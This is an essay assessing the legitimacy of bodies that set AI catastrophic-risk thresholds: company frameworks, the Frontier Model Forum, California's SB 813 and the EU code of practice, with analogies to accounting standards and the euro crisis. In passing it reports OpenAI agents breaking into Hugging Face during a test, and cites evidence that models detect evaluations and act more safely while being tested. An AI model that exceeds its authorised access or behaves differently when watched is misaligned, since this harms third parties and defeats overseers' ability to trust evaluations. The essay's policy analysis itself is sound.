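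The floors should be plain conditions rather than numerical scores, since nobody could defend excluding a body that scores 0.39 and accepting one that scores 0.41. For input, an elected legislature should have set the risk limit. If it did not, the companies bound by the limit should not be able to outvote everyone else. For throughput, the committee should give reasons for rejecting objections, and an inspector whom the committee cannot dismiss should be able to see its secret evidence.

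A minimum standard for output legitimacy can include only what an assessor can check. Scharpf's output arguments refer to structures and procedures that generally keep policy directed at the common interest. An assessor can check whether outsiders have estimated the harm that the most dangerous permitted model could do, whether a second laboratory has designed its own test, and whether the threshold expires unless the committee renews it.

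When outsiders cannot judge an institution's performance, Buchanan and Keohane would presume it illegitimate if it persistently refuses to release the information needed to evaluate it. They compare it with a used-car seller who won't let the buyer's mechanic look at the car, which gives the buyer good reason to suspect a fault without knowing what it is. However, openness does much less to show that a threshold is safe than secrecy does to raise suspicion, because inspectors cannot test a threshold by letting a catastrophe happen, as a mechanic can test a car by driving it.

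The minimum standards should also rise with the stakes. A committee needs very little public input to define the word "novice", but it might need the backing of an elected legislature to set a limit on mass deaths.

The best reply is that floors may lead to more deaths. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people is 1% without any threshold, 0.2% under body A's threshold and 0.5% under body B's. Expected deaths would be 20,000 a year under A and 50,000 under B, so choosing B over A would lead to an average of 30,000 more deaths a year. Many of the people at risk would surely prefer A's threshold to having a vote.

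If the figures are reliable, this reply is very strong. But reliable figures would make output observable, which would remove the main reason for the floors. The figures for real thresholds will be far less certain, and the two bodies will probably disagree about them.

A legislature can also adopt A's threshold without giving A the right to decide. It could compare the two texts, choose A's because it is stricter, and remain free to change it. The public would benefit from A's expertise, and voters would know whom to hold responsible.

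Sometimes no legislature will act and body A is the only one available. Buchanan and Keohane, rightly, would consider accepting a deficient institution if there is no feasible alternative, if doing without one would be sufficiently grim, and if the institution has the resources and the will to correct its faults. If these conditions held, developers would have good reason to obey A's restrictions for now. But they should not take A's approval of a model to mean that the public has to accept the risk, since a mistaken release is much harder to undo than a mistaken restriction.

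### Accounting rules and the 2008 financial crisis

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) is a private body that writes rules for company accounts. The EU has required listed companies to use these rules since 2005. According to Alan Richardson and Burkard Eberlein's *Legitimating Transnational Standard-Setting* (2011), the board initially based its credibility on technical competence.

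In 2008 the board's rules required banks to report many of their investments at market value. When markets collapsed, the reported value of the banks collapsed too. American rules allowed a bank to move some investments into another category in rare circumstances, so that it no longer had to report every fall in price. European governments wanted the same for their own banks and threatened to change the rule themselves.

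On 13 October 2008 the board gave way and amended its standard without the usual public consultation. It let companies backdate the change to 1 July. Deutsche Bank used the amendment to avoid more than €800 million of write-downs and reported a profit for the quarter.

People could reasonably disagree about whether this was a defeat for legitimacy. Elected governments had overruled unelected accountants during an emergency, which might count as input legitimacy. But the change also suited the banks and left investors with less information about the banks' losses, and the board had skipped the public consultation in which investors could have objected. If emergency procedures could be used only to make a rule stricter, the board would have had to consult before it relaxed this one.

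In January 2009 the trustees who oversee the IASB became accountable to a new Monitoring Board. According to *SEC, Others to Oversee Global Accounting* (2009), its members came from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the European Commission, Japan's Financial Services Agency and the international organisation of securities regulators. The board helps appoint the trustees. IAS Plus' *Monitoring Board* describes the board's goal as greater public accountability without impairing the independence of standard-setting.

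The crisis only partly explains this reform. Securities regulators had called for a monitoring body in November 2007, almost a year before the amendment. Accountancy Age's *IASB trustees announce monitoring board* reports that American standard-setters had made the trustees' public accountability a key requirement for adopting the international rules. Even before the worst of the crisis, the board's technical reputation had not been enough for them.

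The reform also did more for accountability than for input. The new overseers were mostly securities regulators, whose job is to protect investors and markets. A bank's accounts also matter to its depositors, its employees and the taxpayers who may have to rescue it, but none of these groups gained a seat. *The legitimacy of IFRS*, a later study of how the standards are made, found that G20 countries dominated the governance structures and that the board depended financially on international accounting firms, the European Commission and the G8 countries.

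Buchanan and Keohane describe a similar problem at the World Bank, which has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. More accountability of that kind can entrench an institution's faults. They therefore want outsiders to be able to challenge an institution's performance, the standards it is held to, and who holds it to them.

A committee that sets AI risk thresholds could face similar pressure to the IASB. Suppose a model from a country's largest AI company fails a biological risk test shortly before launch, while a foreign competitor's model has passed an easier one. The company's government asks the committee to relax its threshold within a week. If the committee relies only on its reputation for expertise, few people outside the field may be willing to defend it.

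### Failed output in the euro crisis

Scharpf sees a more serious failure in the euro. The European Central Bank kept prices stable, as its mandate required, and every member state had approved that mandate. The arrangement's legitimacy depended on the economic theory that a central bank would bring steady growth by controlling inflation, as long as governments avoided large deficits.

Scharpf argues that this theory did not apply to a group of very different economies. A single interest rate was too high for Germany, where it contributed to a long recession in the early 2000s, and too low for countries such as Spain and Ireland, where it encouraged a credit and property boom. When credit dried up after 2008, several governments needed rescue loans, and lenders demanded spending cuts and economic reforms in return.

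These demands had very large effects on people's lives, and voters could do little about them. Before Portugal's 2011 election, every party with a chance of governing had to promise to carry out the terms of the country's rescue. The parliaments of the lending countries could hardly refuse the offers they received. In Scharpf's view, output arguments for the rescue had lost most of their plausibility by 2012, and no adequate input arguments could replace them.

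Earlier European policies had also lacked input, but they caused fewer open conflicts, partly because national governments carried them out and answered for them at elections. Scharpf calls this "legitimacy intermediation", meaning that citizens hold their own government responsible and the government's standing protects the EU. During the crisis, Greek voters could see that the decisions were being made by foreign politicians and European officials whom they had no way to remove.

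Scharpf finished his analysis in July 2012, before the outcome was clear. Later that month the bank's president promised to do whatever it took to preserve the euro, and the pressure on government borrowing eased. The currency survived, and polls have since found strong public support for it. Many economists also put more blame on national governments and poor supervision of banks than Scharpf did. The crisis shows how vulnerable a body without input legitimacy is if the theory behind its output is wrong, but it does not prove that such a body must collapse, and its perceived legitimacy may recover when conditions improve.

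A body that sets AI risk thresholds could likewise follow its own rules perfectly while relying on a false assumption, such as that success in a laboratory test predicts success in making a weapon, or that a model's safeguards will hold for as long as it is in use. It would also have less evidence than economists had before the euro began. They had decades of data on interest rates and had published warnings about the currency.

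A parliament could lend legitimacy to an AI committee, much as national governments did for the EU, but only if it has a real chance to reject the committee's threshold. If the committee presents a finished threshold the day before a model's release and says any change would take six months, the parliament's vote adds very little legitimacy.

One of the EU's responses to the crisis was itself a system of thresholds. Under a 2011 regulation, the European Commission monitors indicators such as house prices, private debt and unemployment, and may investigate a country when they cross certain limits. It can then recommend policy changes. Euro countries that persistently refuse can face fines, which other governments can stop only by a qualified majority. Scharpf objects that governments do not directly control most of these indicators, and that the regulation does not specify what they should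 do about them. The Commission therefore has wide discretion once an indicator crosses a limit.

An AI threshold could create the same kind of discretion. Suppose a rule requires a developer to take "appropriate measures" if its model doubles novices' success rate. A parliament may have approved the figure, but whoever decides which measures are appropriate could demand anything from an extra warning to a complete halt. An assessor should apply the input floor to that decision as well as to the figure.

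### What people count when they judge rule-makers

Survey experiments can show which features of a body make people more willing to accept it. In an invented example, 1,000 people read about a committee that limits biological risk from AI. Half, chosen at random, read that company staff hold most of the seats, and the other half read that company staff hold a minority. On average, the first group rates the committee's acceptability at 4.8 out of 10 and the second at 5.6. Because the assignment was random, the researchers can attribute the 0.8-point difference to the description, apart from sampling error.

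Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg used this method in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019). They surveyed people in four countries in different world regions about organisations dealing with economic, security and climate policy, varying the descriptions of how an organisation made decisions and how well it performed. Both affected people's belief in its legitimacy, which suggests that the public cares about procedure as well as results. Within each, democratic, technical and fairness-related qualities mattered. The number of qualities that mattered was highest for economic policy, lower for security and lowest for climate.

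Other research gives results much more weight. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, 2019) drew on many experiments and found that the strongest influence on whether people accepted a decision was whether it went their way. Fair procedure helped, but far less. However, a favourable decision is not the same as good output, since a company may welcome a lax threshold that serves the public badly.

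The political scientist Bo Rothstein also doubts that elections do much to create perceived legitimacy. In *Creating Political Legitimacy*, he finds little evidence that it comes from the input side, even in the stable Nordic democracies. He puts more weight on the quality of government, by which he mainly means that officials treat people impartially. That would make procedure more important than Schmidt allows. Both claims can be true, because a fair official may win people's trust without acquiring a right to make the rules.

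One experiment applied all three criteria to AI as a decision-maker, though not to the bodies that regulate it. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge decisions made by EU politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. Respondents rated the politicians highest on input. They saw no difference on throughput and output between politicians alone and politicians working with AI. They tended to regard AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. AI systems have changed a lot since then, so people might answer differently now.

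Perceived legitimacy matters in practice. Buchanan and Keohane point out that international institutions will thrive only if democratic publics regard them as legitimate, and an AI threshold that most people distrust may not last long. But experiments of this kind can't show who has the right to decide. Even if the description of the committee's seats in the invented survey were completely false, the second group would still give a rating of 5.6, and the people at risk would have no more say than before.

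The experiments also give respondents information that nobody would have about a real threshold on catastrophic risk, such as a statement that an organisation "has been effective". Respondents will take that statement into account, but real citizens would have only the committee's own assurances and a few years without a disaster. If citizens are inclined to forgive weak input legitimacy when they believe the results are good, a committee could gain their acceptance by sounding confident. An assessor who finds strong public support should ask what people have been told about the committee's results and by whom.

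## Three bodies assessed: the Frontier Model Forum, California's SB 813 and the EU code of practice

Three arrangements come closer to setting limits on catastrophic risk than JTC 21, which did badly on how its seats are allocated and on openness. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of large AI developers that publishes guidance on dangerous capabilities. SB 813, which California's governor signed on 9 September 2026, provides for official recognition of private organisations that assess AI systems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for the most capable models.

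The same five questions apply to each body: what it decides, what gives its decisions force, who has a say, how the work is done and checked, and what evidence there is that it protects anyone.

The answers should be graded in words, because people may be tempted to average numbers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) does this in comparing six AI governance arrangements on criteria from political theory. It grades an arrangement "strong" on a criterion if working institutions meet its requirements, "adequate" if only minor gaps remain, "strained" if the deficiencies cannot be corrected without reform, and "failing" if the core requirements are unmet and no mechanism exists to meet them. Rost did all the grading himself and warns that another analyst could reasonably disagree, particularly about the line between adequate and strained.

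### Company frameworks as the baseline

If no outside body sets a threshold, a developer still has its own framework, a published document listing the abilities it would treat as dangerous and how it would respond to them. Rost included these voluntary commitments in his comparison, although they have the weakest design, because they are what governs the most capable systems. An outside body deserves credit for improving on them even if it falls well short of an ideal committee.

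The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) compares the frameworks that the Forum's six members had in June 2025. These frameworks typically work in two stages. The company first names a capability that would signal danger, such as Meta's example of "PhD level proficiency in biology". If a model has that capability, the company judges whether its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

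The second judgement depends heavily on imprecise adverbs. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms. Two engineers could agree that a release adds a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a thousand deaths and still disagree about whether the safeguards are sufficient, and these phrases give them no way to settle it. Developers have no common numerical definition of a catastrophe either, although the Forum points out that Britain's National Risk Register defines one as more than 1,000 deaths or at least tens of billions of pounds in damage.

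The frameworks also differ in what they compare a model with. Anthropic's first-stage test used the tools available in 2023 as a fixed baseline. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon asked what a model added to the tools already available, including other companies' models. The Forum warns that this second method allows "risk creep". Suppose six companies each release two models a year, and each model raises novices' chance of making a weapon by 10% over the best tool then available. Each increase is small, but after a year the chance has more than tripled, because 1.1¹² is about 3.1. If the companies had used a fixed baseline and set the limit at double the original chance, the eighth release would have exceeded it.

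Some of the frameworks allowed a company to relax its safeguards in response to a competitor. OpenAI could do so if another developer had released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. It first had to confirm that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic and Google had related provisions. These provisions are defensible because holding back one model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But they also mean that the least careful developer can influence everyone else's safeguards.

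Anthropic has since shown how easily a company can revise its own commitment. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version also added risk reports and safety roadmaps, which may well give outsiders more information than the old policy did. Still, no public authority had to approve the change, and the people at risk had no vote on it.

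The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) to publish a framework and comply with it. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company therefore has to give reasons for loosening a threshold, but no one has to accept them.

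The companies' best defence is that a strict promise can be pointless if only one company keeps it. The Forum argues that fixed standards could handicap a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards, and may be unsustainable without industry-wide or international rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for binding rules. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), he argued that frontier models should have to pass outside tests and that release "should be blocked or reversed" if they fail. This defence is a good argument for legislation, but it gives the public much less reason to accept the limits that companies choose in the meantime.

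A published framework doesn't guarantee that a company will notice danger in time. OpenAI had one in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test and the company took days to find out.

### The Frontier Model Forum: guidance without a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum explains which kinds of thresholds exist and how its members use them, but does not set thresholds itself. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares thresholds based on computing power, capability, risk and harmful outcomes. It finds that capability thresholds are the most common, partly because companies can measure a capability more easily than they can estimate the probability of a disaster. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), also from the Forum, deals with biological risk and draws on discussions between member companies and biosafety experts. Another Forum report, on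 testing for dangerous capabilities, describes developers themselves specifying in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk.

The Forum's position on who should choose the acceptable level of risk is close to that of its likely critics. In its February 2025 brief, the Forum wrote that setting risk thresholds means facing "normative tradeoffs" and should follow a discussion among many parties. In June, it added that the final decision requires public debate and institutions that represent collective values. This position is also the Forum's best defence, because an association needs far less authority if it openly leaves the decision to others than if it claims to make it.

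No government requires anybody to follow the Forum's publications, but they could acquire legal force indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists identifying best practices among the Forum's main tasks. If a company cited a Forum recommendation in its framework, the state could enforce it against that company even if no legislator had read it, at least until the company rewrote the framework.

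A survey can also change behaviour without legal force. If the Forum reports that most of its members measure risk relative to tools already on the market, another developer can call that standard practice. The Forum finds an emerging consensus that frameworks should cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI. That list seems sensible, but it comes largely from the frameworks of six companies, and their agreement on which risks to cover is not evidence that they agree on how much risk to accept.

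Only developers have a formal say in the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Membership* listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in mid-2025. To join, a company must publish its guidelines for managing the risks of frontier models, commit to funding the Forum for at least three years, and show that it can develop or deploy such models at scale. Members' representatives make up the board, and members' fees pay for the work. A hospital association could attend a workshop but would not qualify for membership.

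The Frontier Model Forum's member companies hold every vote, which is normal for an industry association, and the Forum is open about it. But this would disqualify the Forum from setting a limit on the risk of mass deaths, because the companies voting on the limit would be the ones bound by it.

The Forum does better on procedure than its membership might suggest, because it publishes its reports free of charge and asks for comments on them. In 2026 it released a first common scale for rating the severity of failures in a model's cyber safeguards. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites comments until 21 December and commits the Forum to testing whether different assessors give similar ratings. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind defends the scale as a way for organisations to assess failures consistently and deal with the worst first. However,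 the Forum will review the comments in consultation with its members, so the final choice stays with the companies. It is also not established that outside comments have changed any of its earlier publications.

A common scale could gradually become something closer to a threshold. If the members agreed, for instance, to withdraw a model whenever a failure got the highest rating, the people who defined that rating would be deciding when a model is too dangerous. An assessor should then reassess the body's legitimacy.

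It would be hard to show that the Forum has made anybody safer. The most convincing evidence would be a member that tightened a threshold or delayed a release because of what it learned there, and no such case has been established. The Forum may have prevented harm by helping companies share warnings, but outsiders can't easily tell.

### SB 813: a state agency approves the private verifiers

SB 813 changed so much in the legislature that a description of one version can be badly wrong about another. For example, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text below a summary of an abandoned draft.

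According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have had California's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. If someone sued over an injury caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

By June 2026 the bill was quite different. A public commission of seven would have written the standards, including criteria for whether a system had reached an "appropriate" level of risk. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the members would have had to consider the system's purpose, the people affected, and how severe and likely the harm was. Private auditors would then have checked systems against those standards. The bill gave no number for "appropriate", but a public body would have been responsible for the judgement, which is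 roughly the division of labour that works best for catastrophic risk.

The signed law has no commission. It recognises "independent verification organizations", AI auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as experts in assessing AI risks. An auditor may be a company, a university, a charity or a single person. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and the criteria for designation.

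These organisations have a large part in choosing how to measure risk, but they do not set a limit on it, and nobody else is required to. Each applicant must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency decides whether the applicant qualifies, and it must consider existing standards and convene working groups to help identify suitable ones. An assessor should therefore judge the private organisations as designers and users of tests, and judge the agency by how well it selects and supervises them.

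SB 53 makes a developer comply with a framework that the developer wrote. Suppose a company's framework requires it to restrict any model that doubles novices' success rate. The company then changes "doubles" to "triples", publishes its justification and hires an auditor. The auditor could correctly report full compliance for a model that would have failed the month before.

Assessments have modest legal force. No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and failing to meet a standard identified under the law does not alone make a company liable. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to such a standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Customers and insurers may care more about an assessment than courts do. The agency must state on its website that the state does not endorse any AI system, but a developer could still benefit from advertising that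 a state-designated organisation had assessed its system.

California's elected legislature passed SB 813, and the Senate approved the final amendments by 37 votes to none. Legislators can amend the law if the results are poor. This gives it a stronger claim to input legitimacy than anything the Forum publishes. But the legislature did not choose a level of acceptable risk, and the signed version guarantees little to groups that represent people at risk. The working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the agency does not have to consult consumer, labour or civil society organisations. The June draft would have given one of the seven commission seats to a representative of workers and another to civil society.

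The California Chamber of Commerce also objected to the commission, telling the committee that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI. It preferred established standards bodies, which can assemble thousands of experts. It warned that the commission's standards might work like regulations without the public notice, comment and judicial review that regulations need.

The second objection is a good one, and campaigners make much the same complaint about JTC 21. It also applies to what replaced the commission, because SB 813 requires no public consultation when a private organisation chooses its methods. The Chamber's point about expertise is weaker, because a commission can take advice on what it does not know, and the committee had suggested working groups for that reason.

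The checks on the private organisations are fairly detailed on paper. The agency must publish its criteria and create a procedure for suspending organisations that mislead it, have serious conflicts of interest or keep poor records. Each organisation must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding. It may redact the report for reasons such as trade secrecy or public safety, but it must describe and justify what it removed and keep the original for five years.

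A companion law will create a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and auditors may not punish employees who expose wrongdoing. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, which is much weaker protection against an auditor hoping for a job offer.

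The most serious weakness in these checks is financial. SB 813 lets an organisation take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. But an auditor may still expect to lose the client after a bad report.

Developers can also shop around for a favourable assessment. Suppose five organisations use different methods, and each has an 80% chance of giving a dangerous model a bad report. If their verdicts were independent, the chance that at least one would clear the model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. In practice their methods would overlap, so the figure would be lower. SB 813 does not require a developer to publish the bad reports it received before the good one. Anthropic has proposed public or pooled funding for evaluators, which would remove much of their reason to please their clients. Requiring developers to disclose every assessment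 they commission would deal with the shopping around.

There is no evidence yet about results. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and an organisation's first report is due no sooner than 12 months after its designation. If the agency uses all the time it has, the first reports will arrive in 2029 at the earliest.

Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, defends this approach in his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. He presents the law as a way to get independent assessments while the federal government is "unable or unwilling" to act, and the announcement calls the framework voluntary and flexible. Starting with a voluntary scheme makes practical sense. Business groups had told the legislature in 2025 that AI auditing was virtually non-existent as a profession, and a law that requires audits achieves little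 if nobody can do them properly. SB 813 could create the auditors that a later, stricter law would need. But while assessment is voluntary, the developers with most to hide are the least likely to ask for it.

### The EU code: each developer chooses and justifies its own limit

The safety and security chapter of the EU code applies to the few developers whose models the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. Signatories must assess every such model for four dangers: loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other dangers.

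The code lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable. A signatory defines its own tiers of risk, explains how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable, and allows a margin of safety. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must take measures such as strengthening safeguards or holding the model back. One developer might restrict a model that doubles novices' success rate, while another might wait until the rate rises tenfold. On the assumptions used earlier, the laxer rule permits nine times as much added risk. Both developers could comply if each adequately justified its threshold to the EU's AI Office.

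Unlike a company's own framework, the code requires that justification. The AI Act's duties on systemic risk bind a developer whether or not it signs the code, but signing gives it a recognised way to show that it meets them. The European Commission can impose fines and, in serious cases, order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Anthropic could rewrite its policy in February 2026 without anybody's permission, but a rewrite that left it unable to meet the Act's requirements would now expose it to these powers.

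The Commission has limited control over the text of the code. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026) describes a complaint from a member of the European Parliament about the code's exemptions from reporting energy consumption. The Commission had said it could only judge whether the code was adequate as a whole, and could not amend particular provisions to bring them into line with the Act. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to explain its legal position. The outcome is unclear.

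The same reasoning would apply to a bad clause about acceptable risk from engineered epidemics, a far more serious matter than energy reporting. The Commission would have to accept the clause or reject the entire code. The Ombudsman also asked why the Commission had not adopted the code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU. That question matters because signing is optional. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

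Thirteen independent experts wrote the code's chapters at the Commission's invitation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the medical AI researcher Matthias Samwald and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired the three working groups on safety and security. By the Commission's count, more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including developers, academics and civil society organisations.

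This arrangement avoided the main input problem at JTC 21, where companies could gain votes by joining a dozen national committees. Here the participants had no votes, and the experts decided what to do with their comments. Influence could still be unequal. In 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that large developers had attended separate workshops with the chairs and that civil society groups had not had the same access.

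The more serious input problem comes after the drafting. A thousand contributors helped decide what a developer must explain, but the code leaves the threshold open, so each company alone decides how many deaths it may risk.

The drafting was much easier to follow than JTC 21's. The experts published three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, about two months late. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. By the March draft it had moved to a list of further risks for developers to consider, and it is not among the four that the final code requires every signatory to assess. The safety part also shrank from sixteen commitments in March to ten in July, partly through tidying. Readers could see that discrimination had been moved and argue about it before the text was final, which is more than the public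 enquiry on a JTC 21 standard usually allows. It is not established whether the companies' workshops caused the change to discrimination's status.

Outsiders can see less of how developers apply the code. A signatory sends the AI Office its framework and a report on each model, but has to publish only summaries, and only if that would help to assess or reduce systemic risk. Both the company's own staff and independent evaluators must test the model. A developer may skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched in good time and found no qualified evaluators. The second exemption may be hard to avoid while there are so few evaluators, but the AI Office should look closely at any developer that keeps using it.

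*Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) summarises the Commission's general defence of leaving details to others: the Act sets the results that companies must achieve, while industry-driven standards and codes of practice supply technical solutions that can adapt to new technology. This is persuasive for test methods but not for the acceptable chance of a mass killing, because that is not a technical solution.

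The code's effect on safety is hard to judge only months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. A decision explaining why a developer had accepted too much risk would be the most informative evidence. It is unclear whether the AI Office has ever told a company that it had done so.

These arrangements also share a problem with testing. Rost cites evidence that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour. If a model acts more safely during tests, the results could mislead a company's staff, a Californian auditor and an EU evaluator in the same way, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

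### The results side by side

In the table, "not established" means that the evidence does not support a verdict. The first column describes company frameworks in general, with Anthropic's as the example.

| | Company frameworks | Frontier Model Forum | SB 813 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it decides | Capability thresholds and acceptable risk for the company's own models. | No threshold. It describes members' practice and proposes a rating scale. | Who is qualified to assess AI risk. The assessors propose their own methods. | Which risks developers must assess and what they must justify. Each company sets its own limit. |
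| What gives it force | The company's promise. SB 53 makes large developers follow their current version. | Nothing directly, though SB 53 gives "industry-consensus best practices" some weight. | Little. Use is voluntary, and an audit is only evidence in court. | The AI Act, with fines and possible recall of a model. |
| Who has a say (input) | Failing: Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause without needing any public body's approval. | Not graded, because it sets no limit. It would be failing if it did, since only developers can join. | Strained: an elected legislature passed it but set no risk level, and public-interest groups have no guaranteed place. | Strained: independent experts wrote it, but each company alone chooses its limit. |
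| How people do and check the work (throughput) | Strained: the text is public and Californian law requires reasons for changes, but nobody outside can reverse them. | Strained: it publishes its work and invites comments, but members control the result. Effect of outside comments not established. | Adequate on paper: published criteria, yearly reports and possible suspension. How it works in practice is not established. | Adequate: public drafts and a regulator that can ask questions, though full reports on models stay secret. |
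| What shows that it protects people (output) | Strained: companies test for danger, but OpenAI's framework did not prevent the Hugging Face attack. | Not established: no known case of a member tightening a threshold because of it. | Not established: the first reports may not appear until 2029. | Not established: no known decision that a company's limit was too lax. |

None of the three bodies has a good claim to set a limit on catastrophic risk, and none directly sets one. Companies still set the limits. The EU code improves most on the baseline, because a public authority can demand a company's reasons and act if they are poor. SB 813 might eventually provide useful independent evidence, but a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can opt out.

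### Where another assessor could disagree

The Forum's lack of an input grade is the easiest result to dispute. An assessor could argue that six companies that build many of the most capable models can set the rules in practice without a formal threshold, and that the Forum should therefore fail. The assessor would be right if developers or regulators began to treat the Forum's publications as the standard of good behaviour. Checking whether the frameworks required by SB 53 cite Forum documents would be a good way to find out.

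SB 813 could earn a better input grade. The legislature considered a public commission that would have judged whether risk was appropriate, but passed a law without one. Someone who puts great weight on elections could argue that this was a legitimate choice and that a voluntary scheme needs no more. The grade of "strained" rests on the assumption that customers, insurers and courts will rely on the assessments. If they mostly ignore the assessments, demanding guaranteed seats looks excessive.

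The EU code's input grade could reasonably be higher or lower. Elected politicians passed the AI Act, and the Commission answers to the European Parliament, so "adequate" is defensible if the AI Office turns out to examine companies' limits seriously. If the office accepts whatever limit a company writes down, "failing" would be fairer, because the public would have no more say over that limit than over one in an ordinary company framework. The throughput grade could also drop to "strained" if someone showed that developers had won important changes in meetings closed to other participants.

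This comparison of three bodies and a baseline can't show why the arrangements are weak. Frontier AI may be unusually hard to govern, or governments may not have tried for long enough. Rost couldn't separate those explanations with his six cases either, because the most capable systems in his sample also had the least developed institutions.
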